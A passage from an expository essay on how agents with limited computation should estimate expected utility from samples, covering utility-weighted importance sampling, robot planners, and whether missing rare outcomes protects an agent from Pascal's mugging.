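The agent has to know p and L to calculate these budgets, but if it knew them, it would have no reason to sample. With p = 0.01 and L = 1,000, it could work out that accepting is worth −9, refuse immediately and get 0, whereas the optimal budget of 448 samples gives it −0.55.

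The same difficulty affects other rules for deciding when to stop thinking. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) describes a standard rule: an agent should continue only while the expected improvement from another unit of thought exceeds its cost. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) applies this rule to a shopper deciding whether to try on another pair of jeans. The shopper knows roughly how much jeans vary, so they can estimate the gain from trying another pair. But if a planner estimates the variation from its own samples, and none of them contains a disaster, it will conclude that another sample would add nothing.

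An agent that optimises its own budget also risks a regress, because it has to solve a harder problem than the original one, and that takes time too. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) proposes to avoid this by assuming that the agent can't reason about its own limits. In one example, an agent draws numbers and keeps the highest. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best sample size is 35, which an outside observer can calculate while the agent only draws samples.

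A better reply is that an agent may know what its choices are usually like without knowing much about the one it faces. Suppose 10% of the options it meets have a 0.01 chance of losing 1,000, and the rest are harmless, but it can't tell them apart without sampling. If it accepts everything, the benefits and losses cancel out and it gets 0 on average, the same as if it refuses everything. If it takes 219 samples per option, it gets about 0.58. It needs to know only the general mix of options, which it could have learned from experience or inherited through evolution.

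This reply works less well as the dangers become rarer. If the dangerous options have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000, the best budget is again zero and sampling can't improve on 0. Experience may also hide the problem by making a habit of not thinking look successful. An agent that repeatedly accepts the option in the last row of the table loses 9 per choice on average, but it has a 90% chance of getting through its first 1,000 choices without a loss.

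Ostwald, Starke and Hertwig (2015), in *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience*, calculate how many outcomes an agent should draw from a gamble when it knows the possible payoffs but not their probabilities. The agent starts with a belief about how likely each probability is and fixes the number of draws in advance. In one example, each draw reduces the agent's utility by 0.001, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if its estimate of the probability is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise. The best number of draws is then 19. An agent that is confident enough to begin with should not draw at all. Ostwald and colleagues stress that these numbers are optimal only relative to the agent's beliefs, which may be badly wrong.

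Their examples also leave out the size of the loss, which is what makes rare disasters important. An agent that accepts any estimate within 0.2 of the truth would accept an estimate of zero for a 15% chance of death. In another version, the penalty is the square of the error, so the penalty for treating a 1% risk as zero is 0.0001, whether the risk is of losing a dollar or a life. The framework allows utility functions that include the size of the loss, but the agent would have to know that size before it started sampling.

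People sample more when they know the stakes are high. Hertwig and Pleskac report that when payoffs were about ten times as large as in other studies, the median number of draws across both gambles rose from 11 to 33. Sampling more is sensible, but people would still usually miss very rare outcomes. If they divide their draws equally between the gambles, their chance of seeing a 1 in 1,000 outcome in one of them rises from about 0.5% to 1.6%.

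Vul and colleagues recognise this problem, pointing out that an agent with few samples might play Russian roulette without ever considering the chamber that holds the bullet. They tentatively suggest that the agent simulate high-stakes outcomes more often than their probabilities warrant, rather than take more samples.

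## Should rare extreme outcomes be simulated more often than they occur?

A planner can find rare disasters with little computation if it simulates them far more often than they happen and then corrects for the difference. Lieder and colleagues argue that people do something similar, which would explain why car accidents and jackpots come to mind so easily.

### Drawing from one distribution and correcting for another

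Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. The planner draws outcomes from a distribution q instead of their true distribution p. It weights each drawn outcome o by p(o)/q(o), so an outcome that it draws ten times too often counts a tenth as much. It then averages the weighted utilities.

In the running example, a gamble has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000,000. If the planner draws the prize half the time, each prize has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and counts as 2,000. In 100 draws it gets about 50 prizes, so its estimate is close to the correct 1,000. The standard deviation of the estimate is 100, compared with about 3,160 under representative sampling, and the chance of never drawing the prize is about 1 in 10^30.

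Lieder and colleagues use a version that divides by the sum of the weights w instead of the number of draws:

estimate = Σ w(o) u(o) / Σ w(o)

Normalizing the weights cancels any constant factor, so the planner only needs to know their relative sizes. It also introduces some bias when the sample is small. With a single draw, as in the model of St. Petersburg bids, the estimate is the utility of the outcome drawn.

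### Which outcomes to oversample

The planner can choose any q, so Lieder and colleagues look for the best one. A wrong choice costs the agent no more than the errors in its utility estimates allow, so they try to minimise the expected squared error. This is the square of the bias plus the variance. With s draws, the squared bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/s² and the variance in proportion to 1/s. When s is large, nearly all the error therefore comes from the variance, which is approximately

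(1/s) × Σ p(o)² (u(o) − E[U])² / q(o)

where E[U] is the expected utility. This sum is smallest when the ratio p(o)|u(o) − E[U]| / q(o) is the same for every outcome. If one outcome had a higher ratio than another, shifting a little of q towards it would reduce the total. The best distribution is therefore

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − E[U]|

In the running example, the prize gets a weight of 0.001 × 999,000 = 999 and the empty result gets 0.999 × 1,000 = 999, so the planner should draw each half the time. The same holds for any gamble with two outcomes, however improbable one of them is.

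The obvious problem is that the formula contains E[U], the number the planner wants to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest substituting the average utility of past outcomes in similar situations or, if the agent has no such average, zero. With zero, the agent simulates each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of the gain or loss, p(o)|u(o)|. They call this utility-weighted sampling. Each draw then has a weight proportional to 1/|u(o)|, and the estimate becomes

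(gains drawn − losses drawn) / Σ 1/|u(o)|

The denominator is always positive, so the agent acts if it has drawn more gains than losses.

In Russian roulette, the agent imagines death in all but about 5 in a billion draws, so one draw can replace 51 representative ones. For the motorcyclist, Lieder and colleagues calculate that a single weighted draw includes the disaster at least 99.85% of the time, whereas almost 700,000 representative draws have only an even chance of including it.

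The motorcyclist's estimate is still very inaccurate, usually minus a billion after one draw, while the true expected loss is about 1,000. But the sign is right, and the rider only needs the sign to decide to wear a helmet.

### Choosing by tally

To choose between two uncertain options, the agent simulates pairs of outcomes, one for each option. It draws each pair in proportion to the pair's probability times the size of the difference between the two utilities. It never simulates a case in which two lottery tickets both pay 1,000, because the two utilities are then equal.

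Lieder and colleagues show that the choice then reduces to a simple heuristic. The agent imagines a few events, notes which option does better in each, and picks the one that does better more often, or picks at random if they tie. It can ignore the size of each difference because a larger difference already makes the agent more likely to imagine that event.

In their example, a gamble has a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1, and the alternative is a sure $1. If utility is proportional to money, the gamble is better by 98 when it wins and worse by 2 when it loses. The agent therefore imagines winning with probability (0.1 × 98)/(0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 2), or about 84%. With two draws, it imagines two wins 71.4% of the time, one of each 26.2% of the time, and two losses 2.4% of the time. Overall, it takes the gamble 84% of the time. The gamble is the better choice because it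 is worth $9 on average. A planner that averaged two representative draws would take it only 19% of the time. With a third weighted draw, the agent would take it about 94% of the time.

### Evidence from memory and choice

If people imagine events this way, they should overestimate how common extreme events are. To test this, Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Participants estimated how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015 and rated how extreme each event was. The rank correlation between extremity and relative overestimation was 0.46 across 37 events, but only 0.14 across individual judgments. Participants overestimated murder by a factor of about 160 and underestimated headaches by 4%. *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, by Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths,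 reports an earlier version of the experiment, with a correlation of 0.53 across events.

The more extreme events in the 2015 list were also much rarer (a correlation of −0.67), and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. An experiment by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch provides better evidence. Participants repeatedly chose between doors. Some risky doors gave 40 points or nothing, and others took 40 points or nothing. The two results were equally likely, so rarity can't explain why participants tended to remember the extreme one first and think it more common than the zero.

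Lieder and colleagues also fitted their model to data from a choice-prediction competition and tested it on 60 new problems in which people knew the odds. The model's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological model in which people distort probabilities. The best models in the comparison had errors of about 0.012. But prospect theory correctly predicted which option most people preferred 93% of the time, compared with 87% for their model.

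The model is also quite flexible. The best-fitting number of draws ranges from one to ten across the data sets, and in the one-draw case the fitted model makes 64% of its choices at random. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently measured how much time or effort a mental simulation takes. If it takes little, people should draw so many that these biases nearly disappear. The evidence is therefore stronger that people oversample extremes than that they do so optimally.

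### A rival distribution

The bias–variance argument assumes many draws, but it is attractive mainly because it seems to make one or two draws enough. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* and propose the distribution they later used to model bids for the St. Petersburg game. They multiply Lieder and colleagues' sampling probabilities by an extra factor, √(1 + 1/(|u(o) − E[U]| √s)), where s is the number of draws. When s is small, the agent simulates ordinary outcomes more often than Lieder and colleagues recommend. When s is large, the factor is close to 1 for nearly all outcomes.

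With two draws, the rival model reproduces a well-known pattern in human choice. When a gamble and a sure amount have the same expected value, people tend to gamble on improbable gains and probable losses but take the sure amount when facing probable gains or improbable losses. Lieder and colleagues' model needs random noise in the utilities to produce this pattern. Nobandegani and colleagues also report that their result holds even if the agent overestimates its number of samples by a factor of 100 million. This is odd, because when s is that large, the extra factor is almost exactly 1 unless an outcome is very close to the expected utility, so the agent is using nearly the same distribution that they say fails to produce the pattern.

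Another problem is that the derivation minimises an upper bound on the squared error instead of the error itself. The resulting formula depends on the unit of utility. Multiplying every utility by 100 changes the sampling probabilities as if s had increased 10,000-fold. But this rescaling multiplies both the squared bias and the variance by 10,000, so the distribution that minimises their sum should stay the same.

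Minimising squared error is the wrong aim when the agent draws only one outcome. Its estimate of expected utility is then that outcome's utility, so the error is smallest if the agent always imagines the outcome whose utility is closest to the expected utility. In Russian roulette the expected utility is about −167 million, which is closer to the utility of the small thrill than to the utility of death, which is −1 billion. An agent that minimised squared error would therefore imagine the thrill and play. Utility-weighted sampling makes a larger error but leads to the right choice.

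Some statistical methods therefore optimize the choice of action directly. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) describes one, loss-calibrated Monte Carlo action selection, which selects a sampling distribution that makes choosing a worse action unlikely with as few draws as possible.

### What rule the weighted draws follow

Utility-weighted sampling has a better justification than the bias–variance argument. Suppose an agent decides whether to act, with the reference point at zero. Let G be the expected gain, which is the sum of p(o)u(o) over all outcomes better than not acting. Let L be the expected loss, the same sum over all worse outcomes with the sign reversed. The expected utility of acting is G − L. Since the agent draws each outcome in proportion to p(o)|u(o)|, the chance that a single draw favours acting is

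G / (G + L)

This is above one half exactly when G is greater than L, that is, when acting has positive expected utility. More draws make the majority more reliable without changing which side it favours, so the agent's typical choice always maximises expected utility, even with one draw.

The agent can still make mistakes, but how often depends on how close the decision is. The table shows how often it chooses correctly.

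| Larger of G and L, divided by the smaller | 1 draw | 9 draws | 99 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 56% | 68% |
| 2 | 67% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The probability of the rare outcome matters only through its effect on G and L. In the running example, the expected gain from switching to the gamble (G) is about 1,000 and the expected loss (L) is about 1, so one draw favours the gamble 99.9% of the time. The same is true for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^15. A representative sampler would need about 693 draws for an even chance of drawing the prize in the running example, and about 693 billion for the one-in-a-trillion prize.

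The agent therefore has no effective probability threshold. If its utility is unbounded, it is fanatical, because it will typically give up any sure payoff for a large enough prize at any probability above zero. It accepts the devil's swaps and, unlike a representative sampler, typically prefers the final ticket to the original year of life. Its typical choices also don't form cycles. In the earlier three-state example, A beats B by 1 in two states and loses by 2 in the third, so the expected gain and loss are equal and the agent is indifferent.

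Lieder and colleagues' own examples fit this rule. They show that when the agent compares a gamble with a sure payment of the gamble's expected value, it imagines winning and losing equally often, whatever the odds. If the choice is between $1 and a 1% chance of $100, for instance, winning is $99 better than the sure payment and losing is $1 worse, which exactly offsets the difference in probability. The biases in their simulations appear only after they add noise to the utilities. The noise makes the small loss look like a gain in about 48% of the draws that contain it but almost never makes the large gain look like a loss, so it pushes the agent towards the gamble.

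The same is true of their explanation of the Allais paradox, a famous inconsistency in people's choices. In one of its two problems, the options are:

- a sure $2,400
- a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing

Oversampling extreme outcomes doesn't by itself make an agent depart from expected utility. Most people take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a slightly higher expected value but a 1% chance of paying nothing. In the model, that 1% chance takes up 42% of the draws, but the other 58% favour the gamble, so without noise the agent would typically gamble. With noise, it takes the sure option 56% of the time.

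Under Nobandegani and colleagues' distribution, with one draw and a reference point of zero, a gain or loss of size x counts as √(x² + x) instead of x. Consider a bet with a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining 1,200 and otherwise a loss of 1. Its expected utility is about 0.2, and an agent that uses utility-weighted sampling accepts it 55% of the time. Under their distribution, the agent accepts it only 46% of the time, because small losses count for more. For very large prizes the two formulas are nearly identical, so their distribution doesn't prevent fanaticism.

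Matching expected utility also requires comparing two options directly. An agent that values each option separately can go badly wrong. With the reference point at zero, it never simulates an outcome worth exactly zero. It therefore values a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000,000 at the full 1,000,000, however many samples it draws, and prefers it to a sure 5,000. Moving the reference point to 1 barely helps, because in 90.5% of runs of 100 draws, every draw is the prize. A representative sampler misses the prize about as often. For choices among several options, Lieder and colleagues suggest either separate estimates or a series of two-way comparisons, and the comparisons are much safer.

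Finally, the agent can sample this way only if G + L is finite, which rules out the St. Petersburg game.

### How could an agent draw these samples?

Drawing outcomes exactly in proportion to p(o)|u(o)| ordinarily requires adding up this quantity over every possible outcome. That is as hard as calculating the expected utility, and an agent that could do it could compare G with L directly. Utility-weighted sampling is useful only if the agent can get the draws with less computation.

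Lieder and colleagues propose that people weight outcomes by extremity when they store them in memory, before any later decision. Each experience leaves a trace whose strength is proportional to how far its utility was from what the person expected. When the person later considers the same action, they recall past outcomes in proportion to the total strength of their traces. A rare extreme outcome has fewer traces than a common one, but each is stronger, so recall approximates probability times extremity without the person having to calculate it.

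For example, suppose a gambler has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. If each trace has a strength equal to the amount won or lost, the losses have a total strength of 1,345 and the win has 1,000. The win then comes to mind 43% of the time, although it happened in only 1 of 1,346 plays. Lieder and colleagues show how a simple neural network could learn to do this by strengthening the link between an action and its outcome in proportion to how surprising the outcome was.

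But a person can't remember an outcome they have never experienced. N experiences are as likely to include a rare event as N representative draws are, so the threshold of about 0.69/N applies again, where N is now the number of past experiences instead of simulations. This is still a large improvement for someone with a lot of experience and little time. After 10,000 rides, a motorcyclist has an even chance of having experienced any given event with a probability of about 1 in 14,000 per ride, and can recall it in a single draw if it was bad enough. The chance of having experienced a one-in-a-million disaster is only 1%, and a rider would not survive a fatal one to remember it. People can also learn from news and other people's stories, but these may not reflect how often events occur.

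Forgetting has a similar effect. Lieder and colleagues use both to explain why people often give rare events too little weight when they learn the odds from experience, but too much when they read a description of the odds.

Another method, importance splitting, can find events that nobody has experienced by dividing the path to them into stages. The planner runs simulations toward the first stage, discards those that fail to reach it, and continues from the successes to the next stage. It estimates the event's probability by multiplying the success rates of all the stages. If a one-in-a-million accident requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last, 1,000 simulations per stage produce about 100 successes at each. That takes 6,000 short simulations, compared with about 693,000 complete ones for an even chance of seeing the accident at least once. *ARES* (2016)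 adapts importance splitting to construct plans instead of estimating probabilities.

The method works only if the planner can recognise when a simulation is getting closer to the event. It doesn't help with a disaster that strikes without warning or looks normal in its early stages.

### Planners that oversample critical events

Engineers can instead specify which events a planner oversamples. "Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty", by Luo, Bai, Hsu and Lee, applies this idea to robots and other agents that plan as they go.

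Importance sampling suits planners that work from a small set of sampled scenarios, because it lets them draw rare accidents more often without increasing the number of scenarios. In *DESPOT*, the maximum size of the search tree grows in proportion to that number, so a planner that used a thousand times as many scenarios to find rare accidents could need a tree a thousand times larger.

Suppose a planner uses 100 scenarios to evaluate a decision that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident. If it samples scenarios at their real frequencies, there is a 0.01% chance that any of them includes the accident. If it instead draws the accident with probability 0.05, at least one accident appears in 99.4% of runs. Each accident scenario then gets a weight of 0.00002 to correct for the oversampling, so the planner accounts for the danger without treating it as likely.

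Over many steps, the planner can easily simulate accidents too often. If it raises the chance of an accident to 5% at each of 100 steps, only 0.6% of its scenarios will be free of accidents, and more than half of the time it won't simulate any uneventful trips. Weighting can't make up for trips the planner never drew. Raising the chance to about 0.05% per step would work better, because about 5% of scenarios would include an accident and the planner would still have a 99% chance of simulating at least one accident.

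The result also depends on which dangers the engineer lists. A planner that devotes half of its 100 scenarios to listed dangers has about 50 left for everything else, so it typically overlooks an unlisted event with a probability below about 1.4%, up from 0.69% when all 100 are available. If the engineer lists disasters but no windfalls, the planner will consider rare losses and usually ignore rare gains. A risk manager's de minimis threshold, by contrast, excludes very unlikely losses from consideration.

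## Does missing rare outcomes protect an agent from Pascal's mugging?

A comment posted on LessWrong in December 2014 argues that it does. The page that hosts it, *Open thread, Dec. 15* (2014), lists the author only as "anonymous". The argument has four steps:

1. An agent with limited computing power should draw a limited number of possible worlds from its beliefs and judge its actions by their average results in those worlds.
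2. As its computing power grows, the sample comes to resemble the full distribution, so its estimates approach the true expected utilities.
3. In any realistic sample, the agent is overwhelmingly more likely to draw ordinary worlds than worlds in which the mugger is telling the truth.
4. The agent can therefore have an unbounded utility function and still keep its wallet. The mugging could dominate its decision only if the number of samples exceeded one divided by the mugging's probability, which the commenter says basically never happens.

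The argument's standard for a correct decision is true expected utility, and by that standard the agent should pay the mugger. The commenter accepts that an agent shouldn't ignore a mugging with some finite probability. So the agent refuses to pay only because its estimate of expected utility is wrong.

DanielLC replied that a lack of computing power is a bad reason to refuse, and that an agent with a better reason doesn't need randomness. Such an agent could work out what a sampler would probably do after N samples, and do that. The commenter answered that sampling is much faster than an exact calculation over many variables. Speed explains why an agent would sample, but it doesn't show that missing rare outcomes is good judgement.

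DanielLC's suggestion would remove the lucky hits. But an agent that doesn't know the probabilities would have to repeat its decision procedure and take a majority vote to find its typical choice. Repeating the 100-sample decision in the running example 101 times would take about 101 times as much computation. The 10,100 samples would almost certainly include the prize, but the vote would still almost always go to the sure 1.

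Another user, named bogus, objected that importance sampling wouldn't ignore muggings. The commenter replied that an agent would almost never give in with any kind of sampling, but this is wrong for utility-weighted sampling. Bostrom's mugger offers an expected gain of 100 happy days for a loss of 1, so a single weighted draw favours paying 99% of the time. The argument therefore holds only if the agent uses representative sampling, or at least a method that doesn't favour extreme outcomes so strongly.

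### An agent that only samples

The argument works best for an agent whose beliefs consist only of a simulator. Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* describes people's beliefs in roughly this way. In his account, a person's probability for an event is about the proportion of times their intuitive model of the world would produce it.

Bostrom's mugger first learns what probability Pascal gives to his keeping his promise, then chooses a reward large enough to outweigh the low odds. A pure sampler has no explicit probability to multiply by the reward. If the mugger asked for one, the sampler could only count how many of its samples included the payout, and with 100 samples it would almost never find any. When it found none, its estimate would be zero, and no finite reward could make up for that.

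The agent can still respond to evidence. Some people try to escape the mugging by assuming that the probability of the mugger delivering falls at least as fast as the promised number rises. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that the probability could then be so small that no demonstration of the mugger's powers would convince the agent. An agent that relies on sampling doesn't need such an extreme assumption. If a demonstration raised the probability to 1 in 10, the agent's 100 samples would almost certainly include worlds in which the mugger delivers.

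### How the protection runs out

A tiny chance per decision adds up over many decisions. Suppose a billion copies of the agent each meet Bostrom's mugger once a day. If they draw 100 samples per decision, about one copy pays every 270 years, but if they draw a million, about 36 pay every year. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* applies the same reasoning to a world of 8 billion people, where one-in-a-billion events happen regularly.

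A sampler that gets a hit can also lose far more than its wallet. With 100 samples, a single hit makes it value Bostrom's offer of 10^18 happy days at 10^16 days, although the offer's expected utility is only 100 days. The sampler would give up the rest of its life for the offer, while an expected-utility maximiser would give up at most 100 days. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, a mugger could ask for almost anything, including help with bombing buildings. If the copies share a bank account, a hit for one copy is enough to empty it.

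A clever mugger would therefore promise less and try to sound more believable. Once a single hit settles the choice, a bigger promise gains him nothing, but a more plausible story makes a hit more likely. If he can raise the probability of his story to 1 in 1,000, about 95 of every 1,000 agents with 100 samples will pay, as long as he promises each of them more than 100 times what he asks for.

The agent may also draw some other far-fetched possibility. Suppose there are a million of them, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million, and no two can be true together. Their combined probability is 1%, so an agent with 100 samples draws at least one in about 63% of runs. If the stakes in each are vast, whichever one it draws will determine its choice. In those runs the agent acts on a far-fetched possibility that no mugger suggested, and usually on a different one each time.

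*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that the mugger's offer also draws attention to other unlikely hypotheses, such as that the mugger is an evil tempter. Suppose a tempter who takes 10^18 happy days from anyone who pays is exactly as likely as an honest mugger. An expected-utility maximiser would find that the two cancel out, so it would keep the wallet. A sampler that draws only one of the two ignores the other, so it pays in half of the runs where this happens.

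More computing power also weakens the protection. An agent needs about 7 × 10^15 samples for an even chance of drawing a world in which Bostrom's mugger delivers. That takes 80 days at a billion samples per second and less than two hours at a trillion. But one commenter on Sotala's post puts the chance that a mugger is honest at something like 1 in 10^100. An agent drawing a trillion samples per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have drawn a world in which that mugger is honest, so the 2014 comment is right that the sample will never be large enough for muggings this improbable.

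### Missing disasters too

The agent overlooks improbable disasters for the same reason that it overlooks the chance that a mugger is honest. Someone can exploit this by paying it small sums to accept a tiny risk of ruin. A commenter on Sotala's post describes an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets, in which every ticket holder receives $1 except one, who must pay $20,000. Each ticket loses about $1 on average, but an agent with 100 samples accepts a ticket in 99% of runs, and would do so just as often if the penalty were a trillion dollars.

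*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a similar game that exploits people who deliberately treat small probabilities as zero. If someone ignores probabilities of 1/20 or less, a swindler can roll a 20-sided die, pay them a penny for any result from 1 to 19, and take everything they own on a 20. According to the essay, the game can be adapted to any cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the victim lasts longer on average, but the game is no better for them.

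An agent can handle repeated risks more easily if it simulates whole courses of action instead of single decisions. Suppose a self-driving car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing each time it overtakes. A planner that simulates one overtaking manoeuvre 100 times will usually see no crash. If it instead simulates 100 driving careers of 10,000 manoeuvres each, about 63 of them will include a crash. This takes a million simulated manoeuvres, but the planner can run them once and use the result as a policy.

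Simulating whole lives barely weakens the agent's protection against muggers. Even if Pascal met Bostrom's mugger every day for 80 years, the chance that any of the promises was genuine would be about 1 in 340 billion. The agent can therefore notice risks that are small on each occasion but likely over a lifetime, while still missing muggings. It also misses disasters that are improbable even over a lifetime.

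### Counting payoffs over a lifetime

Sotala also considers whole lifetimes, but proposes ignoring small probabilities deliberately. Sotala starts from the idea that expected utility is a sensible guide to single bets because an agent makes many bets, so its results come close to the average. This reasoning fails for muggings. Sotala imagines someone who accepts one deal per second for 60 years, each with a 1 in 10^21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. After about 1.9 billion deals, the chance that none has paid off is 0.999999999998.

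Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a type of deal if it would pay off fewer than R times, on average, over the agent's lifetime. In one example, R is 1, the agent has 1,000 units of time, and it must choose one action to repeat:

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of a payoff | Expected utility per attempt | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
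| B | 3 | 1 in 10^14 | 10^(Graham's number) | about 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

Graham's number is far too large to write out, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose B. Sotala's agent chooses C.

The difficulty is choosing R. Sotala concedes that 1 is too high, because most people can expect less than one serious car crash in their lives, so with R = 1 they would not wear seat belts. Sotala mentions 0.001 as a possible value for a cautious person but finds no principled way to choose a value. A commenter objects that any value below 1 just excludes the mugging by definition.

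A sampler that simulates n whole lifetimes typically misses a rare payoff if the chance of getting it at least once in a lifetime is below 0.69/n. When that chance is small, it nearly equals the expected number of payoffs per lifetime, so the sampler behaves like Sotala's agent with R = 0.69/n. An R of 0.001 corresponds to about 690 simulated lifetimes.

The sampler does better on two objections to Sotala's rule. One commenter imagines that unhealthy food adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Sotala's agent ignores the risk if it considers the diseases one by one, but counts it if it considers "some disease or other". If the diseases are independent, 63% of the sampler's simulated lives contain at least one of them, however it groups them. The same commenter objects that someone with a lifespan of 80 years would ignore a vast harm that happens every 80.01 years, but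 devote their life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. The sampler is almost equally likely to include either harm in its simulations.

But Sotala's rule has a justification that the 2014 argument lacks, because the length of a life affects how many payoffs an agent can expect to receive, not just how many it imagines, as the number of simulations does. A critic can still ask why a vast benefit should matter less because the agent probably won't live to see it, especially if it goes to other people. Sotala recognises this problem and asks whether to use the lifetime of the agent, its species or something else.

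### Clipping the extremes of a policy

Stuart Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* also judges a whole course of action at once, but it limits utilities instead of counting payoffs. For each possible policy, meaning a complete plan for how to respond to anything it might observe, the agent finds the utility levels that mark off the best and worst outcomes, up to a small probability ε at each end. It lowers any utility above the upper level to that level, raises any utility below the lower level to that level, and then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. This resembles tail discounting applied to a whole future rather than a single choice, except that the agent keeps the extreme outcomes with limited utilities instead of dropping them.

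Armstrong illustrates the rule with coupons that cost almost nothing and pay 1 with a small probability:

- If the agent will be offered one coupon with a 0.75ε chance of paying, it doesn't buy it.
- If it will be offered two such coupons, it buys both, because the chance that at least one pays is about 1.5ε.
- If there is only a 50% chance that it will be offered a coupon that pays with probability 1.5ε, it plans not to buy it, because the overall chance of a payoff is 0.75ε.

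The agent therefore takes repetition into account. A commenter worries that a self-driving car with this design would ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash every time it overtook. It would if it applied the rule to each manoeuvre separately. Under Armstrong's original rule, the car would consider its 63% chance of crashing over 10,000 manoeuvres, which is far above any reasonable ε.

Repetition also makes the agent vulnerable to muggers. With ε at one in a million, it would ignore a single mugger's offer with a one-in-a-billion chance of reward. But if it expected well over 1,000 such independent offers, it would plan to accept them all for a large enough reward. Another commenter suggests that the agent could get around its rule by setting up an insurance company to buy improbable rewards from its subagents at a fair price. Each subagent would then receive a guaranteed payment for its small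 chance of a reward, so it would no longer ignore that chance.

A commenter raises a more basic objection, that the stated utility function doesn't represent the agent's real preferences. Suppose the agent refuses to give up 1 unit of utility for an ε/2 chance of an outcome with utility 4/ε, even though that chance has an expected utility of 2. The commenter argues that refusing such a bet is what it means to value the outcome less. This objection also applies to the 2014 argument. A sampler can use an unbounded utility function in its calculations, but its typical choices don't show the willingness to take long shots that such a function normally represents.

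Armstrong replies that people's values are fairly settled for everyday events and much more tentative in extreme cases. Some people believe that utility is unbounded and can't find a flaw in the mugger's reasoning, but still want to refuse. Armstrong's design lets them keep their stated values for ordinary decisions. It sets the limit by probability, so they don't have to name a maximum utility in advance.

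Armstrong admits that a realistic agent can't evaluate every policy in enough detail, but it could apply his rule to samples. With ε at 1% and 1,000 simulated futures for each policy, it would lower the ten highest results to the level of the eleventh highest and raise the ten lowest to the level of the eleventh lowest. If a mugger's story had a probability of 1 in 1,000, his reward would affect the agent's choice only if it appeared in at least 11 futures, which happens about once in 100 million runs. An ordinary sampler that also simulated 1,000 futures would draw the reward at least once in 63% of runs. More computing power would make the agent's refusal more reliable. With a million futures, for example, it would lower the top 10,000 results, and only about 1,000 would contain the reward.

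This agent would still overlook disasters with a probability below 1%. Armstrong notes that the two ends of the distribution don't need the same ε, so a designer could clip large gains and leave losses alone. The agent would then reliably refuse muggers who promise rewards while still accounting for every disaster it sampled. But Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat instead of a promise, so the agent's protection against him would again depend on not sampling a world in which he carries out the threat.

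## What changes when the agent is told the probability or can reason about it?

A finite-sample planner refuses to pay the mugger because it almost never samples a future in which the mugger delivers the promised reward. An agent that understands language doesn't have to sample that future by chance, because the mugger describes it. The agent can then estimate how likely the story is to be true and multiply that probability by the reward.

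### Multiplying instead of drawing

Pascal does this in Bostrom's dialogue. He puts the odds that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so trading a wallet worth one happy day for a promise of 10 quadrillion would break even. The mugger offers 100 times as many. Pascal multiplies the probability by the payoff, without simulating any outcomes, and hands over his wallet because the expected value is higher than what he gives up.

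The planner was safe only because it never multiplied the probability by the payoff. Suppose an agent with 100 samples is told the probability in the running example. If it puts that probability into its simulator and samples outcomes, it will usually value the gamble at 0, but if it multiplies the probability by the payoff, it will get 1,000 every time. When the two answers differ, the agent has no reason to trust the sample average, which is only an estimate of the product.

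A sensible agent would use both methods. For an outcome with a known probability p and utility V, it can split the expected utility of an act into two parts:

EU(A) = p × V + (1 − p) × (average utility of all other outcomes)

The agent calculates the first part of the formula and uses its samples only for the second, a technique related to stratified sampling. A motorcyclist who reads that riding without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion can work out an expected loss of 1,000 without drawing 700,000 samples. But the same method makes the agent pay Bostrom's mugger every time, because its samples show a loss of one day and the first part of the formula adds 100.

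The agent can multiply probability by payoff only for possibilities it has put into words. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that a random stranger in a stadium might also give Pascal a vast reward for his wallet, so he shouldn't wait for a mugger to approach him. If the agent multiplies only when someone makes it an offer, other people decide which tiny probabilities it considers. If it tries to include every such possibility, it again has too many outcomes to list, which is why planners sample.

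### What a sample without a hit shows

An agent that knows how sampling works might still want to use its samples as evidence. Suppose it doesn't know the gamble's odds, but it knows that the prize is 1,000,000 and has watched 100 plays without a win. If the chance of winning is p, the probability of seeing no wins in n plays is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

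p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (about 2.996), rounded. With n = 100, the bound is about 0.03, so the gamble could still be worth up to 30,000. The agent's samples therefore don't justify preferring a sure payoff of 1 to the gamble.

The planner's threshold of 0.69/n comes from the same formula, with 50% in place of 5%. The planner typically treats a rare prize as impossible, even though its sample can't rule out a probability more than four times that threshold.

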